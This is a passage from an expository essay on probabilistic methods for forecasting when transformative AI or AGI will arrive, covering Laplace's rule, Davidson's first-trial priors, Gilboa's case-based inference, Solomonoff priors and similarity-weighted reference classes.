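Suppose she starts with 20% on "never", which is odds of 1 to 4, and applies Laplace's rule to the remaining 80%. If "never" is true, 70 failures are certain, while Laplace's prior gives them a probability of 1/71. The likelihood ratio is therefore 71, her odds become 71 to 4, and her probability for "never" rises to about 95%. If she instead uses f = 1/100 for the remaining 80%, the probability of 70 failures is 99/169, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7, and her probability for "never" rises to about 30%.

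It would be rash to become 95% sure that AGI is impossible because researchers have failed to build it in 70 years. The same reasoning would rule out most ambitious projects. The conclusion follows because the prior assigns a high probability to AGI arriving almost at once if it is possible at all. Lowering the prior probability of "never" doesn't solve the problem. If it were only 1% in 1956, Laplace's rule would still raise it to 42% by 2026, compared with 1.7% when f is 1/100.

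Davidson used a similar example to show that a more optimistic f can lead to a more pessimistic forecast. With a starting probability of 20% on "never" and v = 1, Laplace's rule (f = 1/2) now gives a 0.7% chance of AGI by 2036, while f = 1/100 gives 3.9%. The forecast peaks at about 5%, when f is about 1/34. Raising f further lowers the forecast, because the higher probability of "never" outweighs the higher chance of AGI by 2036 if "never" is false.

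The same thing happens when a forecaster is unsure which value of f to use. If she gave equal weight to Laplace's rule and to f = 1/300 in 1956, Laplace's rule should have less than 2% of the weight now. She can't avoid this by keeping her weights fixed, as Davidson shows with a button that either makes a sound half the time or never makes one. Alex gives each possibility 50% and refuses to revise these weights, so he puts the chance of a sound at 25% on every press. Over three presses, that implies a 58% chance of at least one sound. But he also gives a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so his probabilities contradict each other.

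### What the formula assumes

The least realistic assumption is that the hazard is constant. Nobody could have built AGI with the computers of 1957, yet the formula gives the first year of research the highest chance of success. Davidson tested how much this matters by modelling AGI as a set of independent components, each with its own first-trial probability. The yearly chance of completing the set starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He set each version of the model to give about a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 was 4.2% with one component, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

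These figures are close together because the model doesn't specify how many components are still missing. When Davidson assumed that exactly three were missing, and applied Laplace's rule to each of them from 1956, the chance by 2036 fell from 20% to 0.8%. That version is pessimistic because it treats the components as wholly unrelated, so even if researchers had completed 997 others, the estimated chance of completing the last three would not rise. But the drop shows how much a forecast can depend on what remains to be done, which the simple formula leaves out.

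A second assumption is that the trials are comparable. Many more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a year today may contain more attempts. A forecaster could instead count each researcher's year of work as a trial. But if the number of researchers grows exponentially, each new year adds about the same proportion to the total number of trials. Oddly, the forecaster will then give about the same chance of success in the next year after a thousand years of failure as after a hundred.

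Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as one trial. When the total grows by 11% a year, each year contains about ten trials, and when it grows by 4.3%, about four. If growth is steady, this method gives the same forecasts as counting calendar years, provided that the forecaster adjusts f to match. The choice of method makes a difference if AI research grows faster than the forecaster assumed when choosing f. Davidson took 4.3% as typical of research and estimated 11% for AI, which raised his probability for the period to 2036 from 4.2% to 7.9%. He also tried counting increases in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. The result then depends on a forecast of how much companies will spend on computers.

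The forecaster also needs a start date, before which failures are weak evidence about the chance of later success. She could argue for 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. This would raise Laplace's forecast for 2036 from 12.3% to 27%, but the forecast from f = 1/100 only from 5.6% to 7.4%. She could also start in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year counts equally, this adds about 7,000 failures and reduces nearly any forecast to around 0.1%. However, a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a recent one. When Davidson weighted earlier years by world population, economic growth or technical progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. With f = 1/100, the chance by 2036 is then between 2.5% and 3.1%.

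Finally, the formula assumes that the forecaster could have observed a success. One reader of Open Philanthropy's report objected that if AGI had arrived early and been highly dangerous, it might have left nobody to record it. If AGI would certainly have killed everyone, any living forecaster sees an unbroken run of failures, whatever the hazard rate was. If the run is therefore no evidence, her forecast for the next ten years returns to its 1956 value, which is 9.2% when f is 1/100.

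It isn't clear that she should ignore the run, because she was more likely to survive if the hazard was low. Consider a man who has pulled the trigger of a revolver 30 times, spinning the cylinder each time, and is still alive. If one of the six chambers held a bullet, he would have had less than a 0.5% chance of surviving. He has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, even though he couldn't have observed any other result. Philosophers disagree about such cases. The problem also affects only the share of the prior in which AGI kills everyone, since people would have been alive to notice any other kind.

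### Whether AGI has a first trial

Some critics deny that an invention has trials in the way a coin has tosses, because there was no first attempt at AGI that might have succeeded. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries without success. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy made a metal strip glow with an electric current, other inventors improved on his results, and by the late 1870s someone was almost bound to produce a practical bulb. Defenders of the model reply that luck still played a part, since Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant fibres to find a good filament. But those tests were similar and took place within a few years, so they are no evidence that the chance of success was the same in 1800 as in 1879.

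Davidson's main reply is that the forecaster can do without trials. She can start directly from a probability distribution over how many years AGI will take. With v = 1, the probability that it arrives in year n is

w / [(w + n − 1)(w + n)]

In this version, f only sets w, the median wait. Choosing f = 1/300 means assuming that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years. People can debate that assumption without believing that anyone ever made a first attempt.

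This addresses the objection that f is meaningless, but it removes the original reason for the distribution's shape, which was that each year counted as a trial with the same unknown chance. Davidson argues that other reasonable shapes would change his results by no more than a factor of two, though he calls the argument inconclusive. The shape does matter to someone who believes in an upper limit. Suppose she counts each tenfold increase in computation as a trial and is 90% sure that AGI will need no more than 20 of them. With v = 1, the formula then implies a 57% chance of success within the first three. If she instead spread her 90% evenly over the 20 increases, the first three would get 13.5%.

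Hindsight can also bias the first-trial probability, f. It is supposed to reflect what it was reasonable to believe in 1956, but the people choosing it know what happened afterwards. A reader of Open Philanthropy's report pointed out that the Dartmouth participants were very optimistic, and suggested that AGI looks "highly ambitious" today because decades of work have failed to produce it. Anyone who lowers f for that reason and then applies the formula counts the same failures twice. Davidson replied that a machine able to automate nearly all labour would have seemed highly ambitious in 1956 as well, but accepted that his knowledge of the failures might have made his range for f too low. To avoid counting them twice, a forecaster has to base f on something other than AI's own record, such as how long other ambitious technologies took to develop.

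## Why full histories outrun the data

All the formulas for AGI in the last section assumed some structure, such as repeated trials with the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster may not trust any such assumption. If she thinks the chance could rise, fall or depend on events she can't foresee, Bayes' rule still works, but she needs a prior over much more than one parameter. She has to give a probability to every complete history, meaning every way everything relevant could turn out, year by year.

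Suppose a forecaster records ten yes-or-no indicators each year for 20 years. One might be whether the price of computing fell by a quarter that year, another whether any government restricted the sale of chips, and the tenth whether transformative AI arrived. A history is a list of 200 answers, so there are 2^200 possible histories, or about 10^60. Transformative AI can't arrive more than once, but removing the histories in which it does still leaves about 3 × 10^55.

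Each year's ten answers can combine in 1,024 ways, only one of which occurs, so after ten years she can discard all but about one in 10^30 of the original histories. But about 10^30 histories remain, and they include every possible continuation of the record, including some in which transformative AI arrives next year and some in which it never does. Her forecast depends on how she divided her prior among these histories, which have been identical up to now.

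### Why information cannot choose this prior

Economists often recommend a state space of this kind. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa and colleagues call it the Grand State Space, because each state settles every question that could matter, including which causes have which effects and how the forecaster gets her information. Learning from experience then poses no special problem. Each state already specifies which generalisations will prove true, so the forecaster only has to rule out the states her observations contradict.

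Gilboa and his co-authors accept Bayesian priors over small state spaces, especially when people have met similar problems before. They object to requiring a prior over a space that includes everything. Suppose a forecaster wants to use the history of other technologies to choose her prior for AI. In that space, the history is part of the state, so her prior has to describe what she believed before she learned it. She can therefore use information to update her prior, but she has none left for choosing it.

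The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied functions that turn evidence into degrees of belief, and a forecaster might want to know which of them to use. An economist would tell her to let each possible state of the world specify the right function and to put a prior over those states, but she would still need grounds for that prior.

Ramsey's method of reading beliefs from choices doesn't help much either. Suppose a person has three options, each of which could lead to any of three outcomes. A state specifies which outcome each option would produce, so there are 27 states. Savage's theorem assumes that she has preferences among all conceivable acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. There are 3^27 such acts, or about 7.6 trillion, but she can choose only three of them.

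The same shortage of grounds appears in more ordinary problems. In *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler describe an admissions officer estimating how likely an applicant is to succeed on a graduate course. She can compare the applicant with past students, although she has to decide which of their characteristics matter. It is harder for a school leaver considering the army to estimate how likely his country is to go to war in the next few years. Most past conflicts are unlike the present one, and he will have no data if he counts only identical conflicts. Statistical regression won't solve the problem, because past conflicts affected one another in ways that nobody can specify precisely.

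He also knows too much about war and peace to treat them as equally likely. According to *Rationality of Belief*, people making most real decisions know too much to use a symmetrical prior and too little to use a statistical one. A forecast of transformative AI is much more like the question about war than the question about the applicant.

### Equal weights

A forecaster who sees no reason to prefer one history to another might give them all the same weight. A yes-or-no question asked once a year for 20 years has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible histories. After 19 years in which the answer was no, only two of these remain. One ends with another no and the other ends with a yes, so the probability of a yes in the final year is 1/2. It was also 1/2 in every earlier year, and would have been after any other record, because half of the surviving histories always continue with a yes. The forecaster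 therefore learns nothing about later years from the answers so far.

These weights match the beliefs of someone who is certain that a fair coin decides every answer, so they are less open-minded than they seem. In the earlier example, a forecaster who weights all 2^200 lists equally is more than 99% sure, before seeing any of the 200 answers, that between 80 and 120 will be yes.

For a one-off event, she can first remove the histories in which it happens more than once. Over 20 years, this leaves 21 histories, one for each year in which the event could happen and one in which it never does. If she weights these equally, the chance of the event in the coming year starts at 1/21 and rises with each year that passes without it, reaching 1/2 in the last year. The chance also depends on how many years the histories cover, since the event has a 48% chance of happening in the first ten years if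 they cover 20 years, but only a 10% chance if they cover 100.

### Weighting by frequencies

Carnap rejected equal weights on histories because they make it impossible to learn from experience. He preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of yeses, then divide that weight equally among the histories with that number.

Over 20 years there are 21 possible totals of yeses, from 0 to 20. Each total gets a weight of 1/21, split equally among the histories that produce it. The one history with no yeses gets the full 1/21, the 20 histories with a single yes get 1/420 each, and the 184,756 histories with ten yeses get about one in 3.9 million each. After 19 noes, only two histories remain possible, with weights of 1/21 and 1/420, so the chance of a yes in the final year is 1/21. Laplace's rule gives the same figure, and the two methods always agree for a yes-or-no question.

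The forecaster can learn again because she has assumed that the answers are exchangeable, which they aren't if a transition is permanent. In 19 of the possible histories, the answer changes from no to yes once and stays there, and Carnap's weights give these 19 together a probability of only 0.5%. If the answer had been no for ten years and then yes for five, his weights would give another yes a 35% chance. Someone who thought the change was permanent would put that chance near 100%.

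Exchangeability also helps less when the forecaster describes each year in more detail. Ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Suppose the same combination occurs 20 years in a row. Carnap's method, applied to the combinations, gives it a 2% chance of occurring again, and the forecaster would have to see it 1,022 years in a row before that chance reached 50%. She could instead apply the method to each indicator separately, which raises the chance that all ten answers will repeat to 63%. But she would then be assuming that none of the indicators provides any information about the others, which is hard to believe of investment, computing power and progress in AI.

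### Histories, analogies and rules

People also reason about the future without dividing probability among complete histories, by comparing the present with earlier cases or relying on a general rule. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2011), in *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework*, put these methods into one model to study how their influence changes as evidence comes in.

Gilboa and his co-authors give the example of an analyst who predicts each year whether the price of oil will rise. Before predicting, she learns whether demand for oil has increased and whether conflict in the Middle East has got worse. She starts with a set of conjectures, each of which is a set of complete histories, and gives each conjecture a weight. Every year she drops the conjectures that the record has contradicted and sets aside any that would allow the price to move either way. She then adds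 up the weights of the conjectures that predict a rise and of those that predict a fall, and chooses the prediction with the larger total. Gilboa and his co-authors compare the conjectures to experts in a room who have to leave when they are proved wrong.

A Bayesian conjecture contains exactly one history. If the analyst gives weight only to Bayesian conjectures, dropping the ones that have failed is the same as applying Bayes' rule, except that Bayes' rule also rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

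A case-based conjecture links two years. One example is that conflict worsens and demand falls in both year 3 and year 12, and that the price moves the same way in both. The conjecture contains a vast number of histories because it leaves every other year open. An analyst who gives more weight to pairs of years with similar conditions is predicting from similar past cases, as many forecasters do.

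A rule-based conjecture, such as "whenever conflict gets worse, the oil price rises", covers many years at once. One counterexample refutes it. It makes no prediction for years when conflict doesn't get worse.

The model includes Bayesian reasoning, but an analyst who gives any weight to the other kinds of conjecture is not a Bayesian. A Bayesian assigns a probability to every history, while this analyst might put 5% on a set of two histories without dividing it between them.

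The analyst never raises the weight of a conjecture that has done well, and Gilboa and his co-authors prove that she doesn't need to. With weights fixed at the start, she can make any predictions she could make by changing the weights as she goes along, because she can work out in advance which predictions a conjecture must have got right to survive until a given year.

### The proposition and its proof

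The main result depends on three assumptions. The analyst gives some weight to Bayesian conjectures and some to case-based ones. Her weights on the case-based conjectures are not too uneven, although older cases may fade quickly in importance. The remaining assumption expresses her ignorance of the process. Let W(h) be the total weight of the single histories that agree with a record h. For any two possible records h and h′ that are t years long,

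W(h) ≤ P(t) × W(h′)

where P(t) is a polynomial, such as t² or t³. With equal weights, P(t) is always 1. The assumption also permits her to think some records much more likely than others, as long as the ratio between them doesn't grow exponentially with time.

Under these assumptions, the weight of the surviving Bayesian conjectures falls towards zero relative to the weight of the case-based conjectures that apply in the current year. This happens whichever history turns out to be true.

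The proof compares two rates of growth. In the oil example, each year has eight possible combinations of demand, conflict and price, so there are 8^t possible records after t years. Their weights can't add up to more than 1, and none can exceed another by more than a factor of P(t), so no record can have a weight above P(t) / 8^t. There are far fewer case-based conjectures because each specifies only a pair of years and the conditions in both. There are t(t − 1)/2 pairs of years and 16 combinations of conditions for each pair.

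| Years | Possible records | Case-based conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 | 160 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 720 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 3,040 |
| 40 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 12,480 |

If the weights on the case-based conjectures are not too uneven, the ones that apply in year t have a total weight of at least c / R(t), where c is a constant and R(t) is another polynomial. The ratio of the other kind's total weight to theirs is then at most P(t) R(t) / (c × 8^t). This ratio approaches zero because 8^t grows faster than any polynomial.

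Case-based conjectures can come to outweigh full histories within a few years. Suppose the analyst plans for 40 years, spreads 99% of her weight evenly over full histories, and divides the other 1% evenly among the 12,480 case-based conjectures. In year 6, the surviving histories still have about twice as much weight as the relevant case-based conjectures. In year 7, those conjectures have five times as much weight as the histories, and by year 21 they have about 75 trillion times as much.

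The Bayesian part of her thinking keeps working while this goes on. The true history's share of the surviving Bayesian weight grows exponentially, but only because she keeps discarding its rivals. Each discarded history also reduces the total Bayesian weight. Gilboa concludes in *A Unified Model of Inductive Reasoning* that if a person doesn't know what type of process she faces and tries to be open-minded about it, Bayesian reasoning will disappear in the limit.

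### Whether the comparison is fair

A Bayesian could object that the surviving histories deserve more trust than this, because after 20 years each has yielded 20 correct predictions, while the case-based conjectures that apply in year 21 have yielded none.

An analyst who spreads probability over every possible history knows from the start that some of them will fit whatever happens. Suppose 1,024 people each write down a different forecast for ten tosses of a coin, so that together they cover every possibility. One of them will get all ten right, but that record is no reason to trust that person's forecast of the eleventh. The record would be impressive if that person had been the only forecaster.

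The result doesn't show that analogies predict well. Each case-based conjecture applies to only one year, so it loses no weight when similar conjectures fail in earlier years. Suppose the oil price alternates between rising and falling, and the analyst relies heavily on the most recent case. Her analogies will be wrong every year but still come to outweigh the Bayesian conjectures. Gilboa and his co-authors say they don't mean to praise case-based reasoning, and that any family of conjectures would produce the same result if it grew slowly enough and always made a prediction. They describe how the influence of different methods would change in a careful person's thinking. Gilboa leaves open whether she would be right to think this way.

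### What a small reserve does after a surprise

Someone who normally reasons as a Bayesian may still give a little weight to rules and analogies. This weight barely changes her predictions as long as events are roughly what she expected, but it matters when something happens that she thought very unlikely.

Suppose an investor puts 99% of her weight on full histories and 0.1% on analogies that would apply after the collapse of a large bank. If her full histories gave the collapse a 10% chance, the histories that include it have a weight of 9.9% once it happens, and the analogies provide about 1% of the remaining total. If they gave it a chance of one in 100,000, the histories that include it have a weight of only 0.001%, and the analogies provide 99%. If they gave it no chance, updating them by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and she would have only the analogies left.

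Gilboa and colleagues give the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 as examples of unexpected events. After the attacks, an investor might have turned to a rule that stock markets fall at the start of a war, or looked at how they moved after Pearl Harbor. In the published version of their article, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) describe people who use a probabilistic model until something unexpected happens, then fall back on cases and rules until they have enough data for a new model. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, reach a similar result for an event that is unexpected under every theory a person holds.

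If growth exceeded 30% next year, almost any reserve would outweigh the bell curve that the earlier forecaster fitted to 150 years of records, and she would have to rely on analogies to judge what came next. But this shift would come only after the transition had begun, too late to help her forecast its date.

### When Bayesian reasoning survives

Bayesian reasoning can still influence a forecast if the forecaster knows something about the process. In the simplest case, she puts 99% probability on one history and turns out to be right. No observation contradicts that history, so its probability never falls below 99%.

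In a less extreme example, the forecaster knows that a process runs in regular cycles but doesn't know their length. She expects a repeating pattern of k noes followed by k yeses, and gives the history for each k a weight of 0.99/2^k. If k is 3, the correct history keeps its weight of about 12% forever, while the weight of the case-based conjectures that apply at each date shrinks towards zero. But if the process isn't cyclical, the record eventually contradicts all her Bayesian conjectures, and she can rely only on analogies.

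With Carnap's weights, if every answer has been the same, the Bayesian conjecture that this will continue keeps a relatively large weight. After a few exceptions, analogies can outweigh the Bayesian conjectures, depending on how quickly the analogies' weights decline. Even then, the predictions may hardly change, since analogies will also favour the most common answer. AGI's record has no exceptions, so a forecaster who used these weights could remain a Bayesian, but only by treating the years as exchangeable.

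An ordinary statistical model can also fail the test, which is more surprising. Suppose the forecaster knows that the answers come from independent tosses of a coin whose chance of a yes is either 1/4 or 3/4. She then knows a great deal, which violates the ignorance assumption. But even the most likely sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of less than one in a trillion, so the weight of the surviving histories still falls exponentially and analogies still come to outweigh them. Gilboa and his co-authors suggest that she should predict the average instead of the exact sequence. The example also weakens their main result, because her model is correct and nobody without advance knowledge of the tosses could predict better. A fall in the weight of Bayesian conjectures therefore doesn't prove that they predict badly. Gilboa and his co-authors get this result partly because their model treats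 every conjecture as either refuted or not, and they leave the extension to probabilistic conjectures mostly for later work.

They also suspect that when a Bayesian prior does survive, the knowledge behind it could usually be expressed as a set of rules. People can sometimes get this knowledge from related cases. For example, astronomers who have seen many comets return at regular intervals will expect a newly discovered comet to do the same, even before they know how long its cycle is.

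The proposition doesn't affect someone who gives all her weight to Bayesian conjectures, because she has no analogies that could take over and can keep applying Bayes' rule indefinitely. She can also use analogies indirectly, by giving more prior weight to histories in which similar cases have similar outcomes. But the framework does show how much she relies on her prior. If her prior satisfies the ignorance assumption, she has spread her belief over exponentially many histories with little indication of which are more likely. Otherwise, she has claimed to know something about the process, and we can ask how she knows it.

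She might try to choose her weights neutrally, for example by minimising her loss in the worst possible history. Gilboa and his co-authors show that she would then treat every outcome as equally likely at every date. With two possible outcomes, she would be wrong half the time on average. Any other set of weights does worse in at least one history, such as the one where the outcome she gave the least weight occurs at every date.

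### Simplicity as a prior

A more promising idea is to give simpler histories more weight. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff made this precise using computer programs. In a fixed programming language, each program that prints a given sequence of noughts and ones gets a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. The weight of the sequence is the sum of the weights of all these programs. A sequence of 200 noughts gets a high weight because a very short program can print it. A typical sequence of 200 coin tosses gets a much lower weight because it has no pattern that would shorten the program, which has to contain roughly the whole list.

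No computer can calculate these weights exactly, because doing so would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output. As a theoretical ideal, though, Solomonoff's prior has a remarkable property. Suppose the true process is one whose probabilities a program can compute, and the shortest program that does so has K bits. Let p_t be the true probability that the next symbol is 1, given the record so far, and let q_t be the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it. Then

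expected total of (q_t − p_t)² over all dates ≤ K ln 2 / 2

Solomonoff's prior is equivalent to a mixture of all computable processes, in which the true process has a weight of about 2^(−K). The mixture therefore assigns any record at least 2^(−K) times its true probability, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and the mixture cannot exceed K ln 2, however long the record becomes. The expected value of that logarithm is the sum of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergences at each date, and each divergence is at least twice the squared error. The total expected squared error is therefore at most (K ln 2)/2.

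If K is 100 bits, the total can't exceed about 34.7, even over an endless sequence, so nearly all the forecasts must be very accurate in the long run. The forecaster only had to assume that some program can compute the probabilities, without assuming exchangeability, a fixed hazard or any other particular structure.

But the bound limits only the total, not when the errors occur. A complete miss, such as giving almost no chance to something that was certain to happen, adds at most 1 to the total, so a total of 34.7 allows more than 30 of them. The bound could rule out a complete miss only if K were less than 3 bits, and no interesting process is that simple. A few dozen bad forecasts may not matter much to someone who makes thousands of similar ones, but a forecaster of transformative AI cares about one date, and she could miss it completely without violating the guarantee.

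The forecaster is quite likely to miss the transition if the record before it is uniform. After a long run of zeros, the shortest program that fits the record is one that prints zeros forever. To predict a switch on a particular date, a program also has to specify the date, which takes extra bits. The prior probability of a switch after n zeros is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. So a switch after 1,024 months gets more weight than a switch after 1,021 because 1,024 is a power of two and is easier to describe, which has nothing to do with how technology develops.

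Gilboa reports a related result: if reality is simple enough for a program to compute, rules that make a prediction at every date will eventually take over from analogies. If it isn't, analogies are likely to dominate. A forecaster can't learn from either result how long the takeover will last or whether it will come before the event she cares about. *Dynamics of Inductive Inference* also shows that simple rules can gain influence by accident. Even completely random data occasionally contain long runs, which lead people to adopt the rule that the run will continue, and the rule then collapses.

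### Simple in which language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Defenders of Solomonoff's prior cite a theorem that limits this effect. For any two languages that can express every program, a translator of some fixed length, c bits, can convert programs from the first to the second, so the shortest program for any sequence is at most c bits longer in the second language than in the first. Since c doesn't depend on the length of the record, enough evidence will outweigh it.

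No such evidence has arrived for histories that are identical so far and differ only after a one-off event, and a difference of c bits can change their relative weights by a factor of up to 2^c. Suppose Anna's language describes a history with a sudden transition in 30 bits and one with a gradual transition in 40, while in Ben's language the lengths are reversed. If these are the only two possibilities and both fit the record perfectly, Anna gives the sudden transition odds of 1,024 to 1 and Ben gives the gradual transition the same odds. Translators of only 10 bits each between their languages are enough to allow this disagreement, and real translators between programming languages are thousands of times longer.

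The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar problem in 1955. He defined "grue" to cover things examined before a certain date and found to be green, and blue things first examined later. All the emeralds examined before that date have been both green and grue. In English, "emeralds are green" sounds like a simple rule, while "emeralds are grue" sounds like a strange one with a sudden change in it. But in a language that had "grue" as a basic word, the definition of "green" would have to mention a date. Similarly, whether a permanent transition counts as a change of course or as more of the same depends on which quantities a forecaster treats as basic.

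In 2026 a critic of numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe applied this idea to whole worldviews. Someone who thinks of advanced AI mainly as a powerful optimiser with the wrong goals can describe a disaster briefly, but may need a long account of how institutions prevent one. Someone who thinks in terms of institutions that manage dangerous technologies may find a safe future simpler to describe than a disaster. If both give more weight to simpler futures, they will consider opposite outcomes more likely.

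Suppose one group of models puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, another puts it at 5%, and both fit the record equally well. If one person's language makes the high-risk group simpler by one bit, and another person's makes the low-risk group simpler by one bit, their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 55% and 30%. With an advantage of three bits each, they are 72% and 13%. With ten bits, they are 79.9% and 5.1%, almost as far apart as the two groups of models.

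A preference for simplicity therefore can't settle such a dispute unless the parties first agree on a language. We don't know whether the two worldviews actually reverse the order of simplicity, because nobody has written either one as a program and measured its length. The translation theorem only sets an upper limit on the disagreement, so two languages could require a very long translator and still rank these futures in the same order. The calculation also assumes that present evidence fits both groups equally well, which is a separate and disputed claim.

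A forecaster might defend her preference for one language over another by arguing that concepts from economics or computer science deserve short names because simple theories that use them have made good predictions elsewhere. This is a much better defence than an appeal to simplicity alone, but it depends on her judgment that the arrival of transformative AI is relevantly similar to the cases in which those theories succeeded.

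## How analogues are turned into a prior

A forecaster can turn judgments of similarity into a starting probability. She lists past cases that resemble the event (her reference class), decides how much each should count, and works out how often they succeeded or how long they took. She then adjusts the probability for whatever is unusual about the new case.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely a new research field is to reach its main goal within 50 years. She finds ten earlier fields with comparable goals, three of which succeeded within 50 years. If she starts with a uniform prior over the chance of success, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 33%.

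One colleague objects that four of the failures had tiny budgets and were nothing like the new field. Without them, three of six fields succeeded, and the rule gives 4/8, or 50%. Another colleague thinks ten cases are too few and adds 20 loosely similar fields, of which only one succeeded, to the original ten. That makes four successes in 30, and the rule gives 5/32, or 16%. All three people agree about what happened in every field and have done the arithmetic correctly, so their estimates differ only because they chose different fields to count.

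The first colleague removed only failures, which should make the others suspicious. Forecasters can guard against this by fixing the inclusion criteria before looking up outcomes, but that is difficult with well-known technologies because they already know how those turned out.

The final adjustment can use Bayes' rule. Suppose the new field is unusually well funded, and such funding was twice as common among the successes as among the failures. The likelihood ratio is 2, so odds of 1 to 2 become even odds, and the probability rises from 33% to 50%. The forecaster can't make this adjustment if she has already used funding to choose the cases, since she would be counting the same fact twice. With only ten cases, a ratio of about 2 might come from just four well-funded ones, two of the three successes and two of the seven failures.

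### Weighting cases by similarity

Instead of either including a case or leaving it out, a forecaster can give it partial weight. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, describe a physician who wants to predict how a treatment will work on a new patient. She has plenty of records, but the patients differ in age, heart condition and much else. If she counts everyone, she ignores these differences, and if she counts only patients identical to the new one, she may have nobody left. Billot and his co-authors propose a formula that covers the ground between these extremes:

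P(outcome) = Σ sⱼ oⱼ / Σ sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the similarity of past case j to the new one, and oⱼ is 1 if case j had the outcome in question and 0 otherwise.

Say the physician has two very similar past patients, each with a weight of 1, and both recovered. She also has ten less similar patients, each with a weight of 0.2, of whom two recovered, three improved and five stayed the same. The formula gives the new patient a 60% chance of recovery, a 15% chance of improvement and a 25% chance of no change. If she had counted all 12 patients equally, the chance of recovery would have been 33%.

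Two conditions on how beliefs depend on records provide most of the justification for this formula. The first, invariance, is that the order of the cases makes no difference. Recent cases can still count for more if each case's description includes its date. The second, concatenation, is that combining two sets of records gives a figure between those each set gives alone. If one hospital's records suggest a 30% chance of recovery and another's suggest 50%, the combined records should give a figure between the two.

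Billot and colleagues prove that anyone who meets both conditions must take a weighted average of the probabilities that each single case suggests, as long as there are at least three possible outcomes and the cases point in sufficiently different directions. The exact formula follows if, in addition, the names of the outcomes make no difference and any outcome absent from the records gets a probability of zero.

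That last assumption is a serious problem for one-off events. No set of records includes "AI transforms the economy", so the formula gives it a probability of zero. To get any other answer, the forecaster has to describe the outcome more broadly, for instance as "a research field reached its founding goal". A broader description covers more past cases, but they have less in common with the one she cares about.

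The formula also works poorly with few cases. With only one past case, it gives that case's outcome a probability of 100%. Billot and colleagues acknowledge that this is extreme and intend the formula for large databases. Laplace's rule avoids the problem by adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure, but it breaks the concatenation condition. Two separate sets of ten failures each give an 8.3% chance of success on the next trial, so the condition requires the combined set to give 8.3% too, but Laplace's rule gives 4.5%.

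Concatenation can also fail when people use cases to learn about an underlying cause. Suppose someone wants to know the chance that the next two tosses of a coin will differ. Starting from a uniform prior over the coin's bias, she would put it at 14% after ten heads and also at 14% after ten tails. After seeing all 20 tosses, she would put it at 48%, because the coin now looks fair. Someone who studies past technologies to understand what drives them reasons this way, and a weighted count doesn't capture what she learns.

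### Where the weights come from

The theorem shows that a person who meets the conditions has some set of weights. But Billot and colleagues accept that it doesn't help her choose them, just as Savage's theorem doesn't help her choose a prior. In the example of the research fields, suppose the forecaster includes the 20 loosely similar fields and keeps the two imaginary observations. Her estimate is 29% if each of the 20 has a weight of 0.1, 20% if the weight is 0.5, and 16% if they count in full.

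Billot and his co-authors think the choice of weights should ultimately be empirical. A forecaster could try different weights and keep those that best predict each past case from the others. If budgets turned out to matter for success and the researchers' nationality did not, she would give more weight to fields with similar budgets.

This works only for characteristics that vary among the past cases. Advanced AI might speed up research on its own successors, and perhaps no earlier technology did so to a comparable degree. If every case in her records has the same value for this characteristic, she can't learn from them how much it matters. She could reasonably treat it as unimportant or as a reason to discard the whole list. Growth after a permanent transition raised the same difficulty.

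### Pooling cases in a hierarchical model

Bayesian statisticians can also use related cases in a hierarchical model, where each case or group of cases has its own parameter and all the parameters come from a shared distribution. The forecaster learns about the shared distribution from the old cases and treats the new case as another draw from it.

Suppose that fields of engineering differ in how often their ambitious projects succeed. Let m be the average success rate across fields, and let k measure how alike the fields are, with a higher k meaning that their rates are closer together. If the rates follow a beta distribution, the standard choice for unknown chances, the estimate for a field with s successes in n projects is

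(k m + s) / (k + n)

With m at 30% and k at 10, a field that has succeeded in both of its projects gets an estimate of 42% instead of 100%. A field with 40 successes in 50 projects gets 72%, close to its own record of 80%. A field with no record gets the average, 30%.

The formula works as if each field began with k m virtual successes and k (1 − m) virtual failures, here three and seven. A forecaster who uses the rule for an event not yet seen must choose these numbers herself, but a hierarchical model lets her estimate them from how much other fields have differed.

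The same method works for development times. Suppose five technologies took 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years to develop. If development times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the forecaster starts with very vague priors for its centre and width, her median for a sixth technology is 40 years and her 80% range runs from about 6 to 250 years. With 500 past technologies that had the same median and spread, she would know the median development time to within a few per cent, but her 80% range would still run from about 10 to 163 years. The remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between technologies, which more cases can't reduce.

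She can then adjust for the time already passed. If 70 years have gone by without success, the 500-case model gives about a 14% chance of success in the next ten years. This estimate assumes that the list includes technologies that people are still waiting for. If five other projects had been running for 200 years without success, half of the ten projects would take more than 200 years or never finish, and a median of 40 years would be much too low.

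A hierarchical model makes the use of analogues more orderly, but it assumes that the new case belongs with the old ones. In de Finetti's terms, the forecaster regards all the cases, including the new one, as exchangeable. She can add measured characteristics, such as budget, to the model to allow for known differences. However, she can't tell from the old cases whether the new one comes from the same distribution. Having 500 old cases makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't make this assumption any safer.

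### The reference class problem

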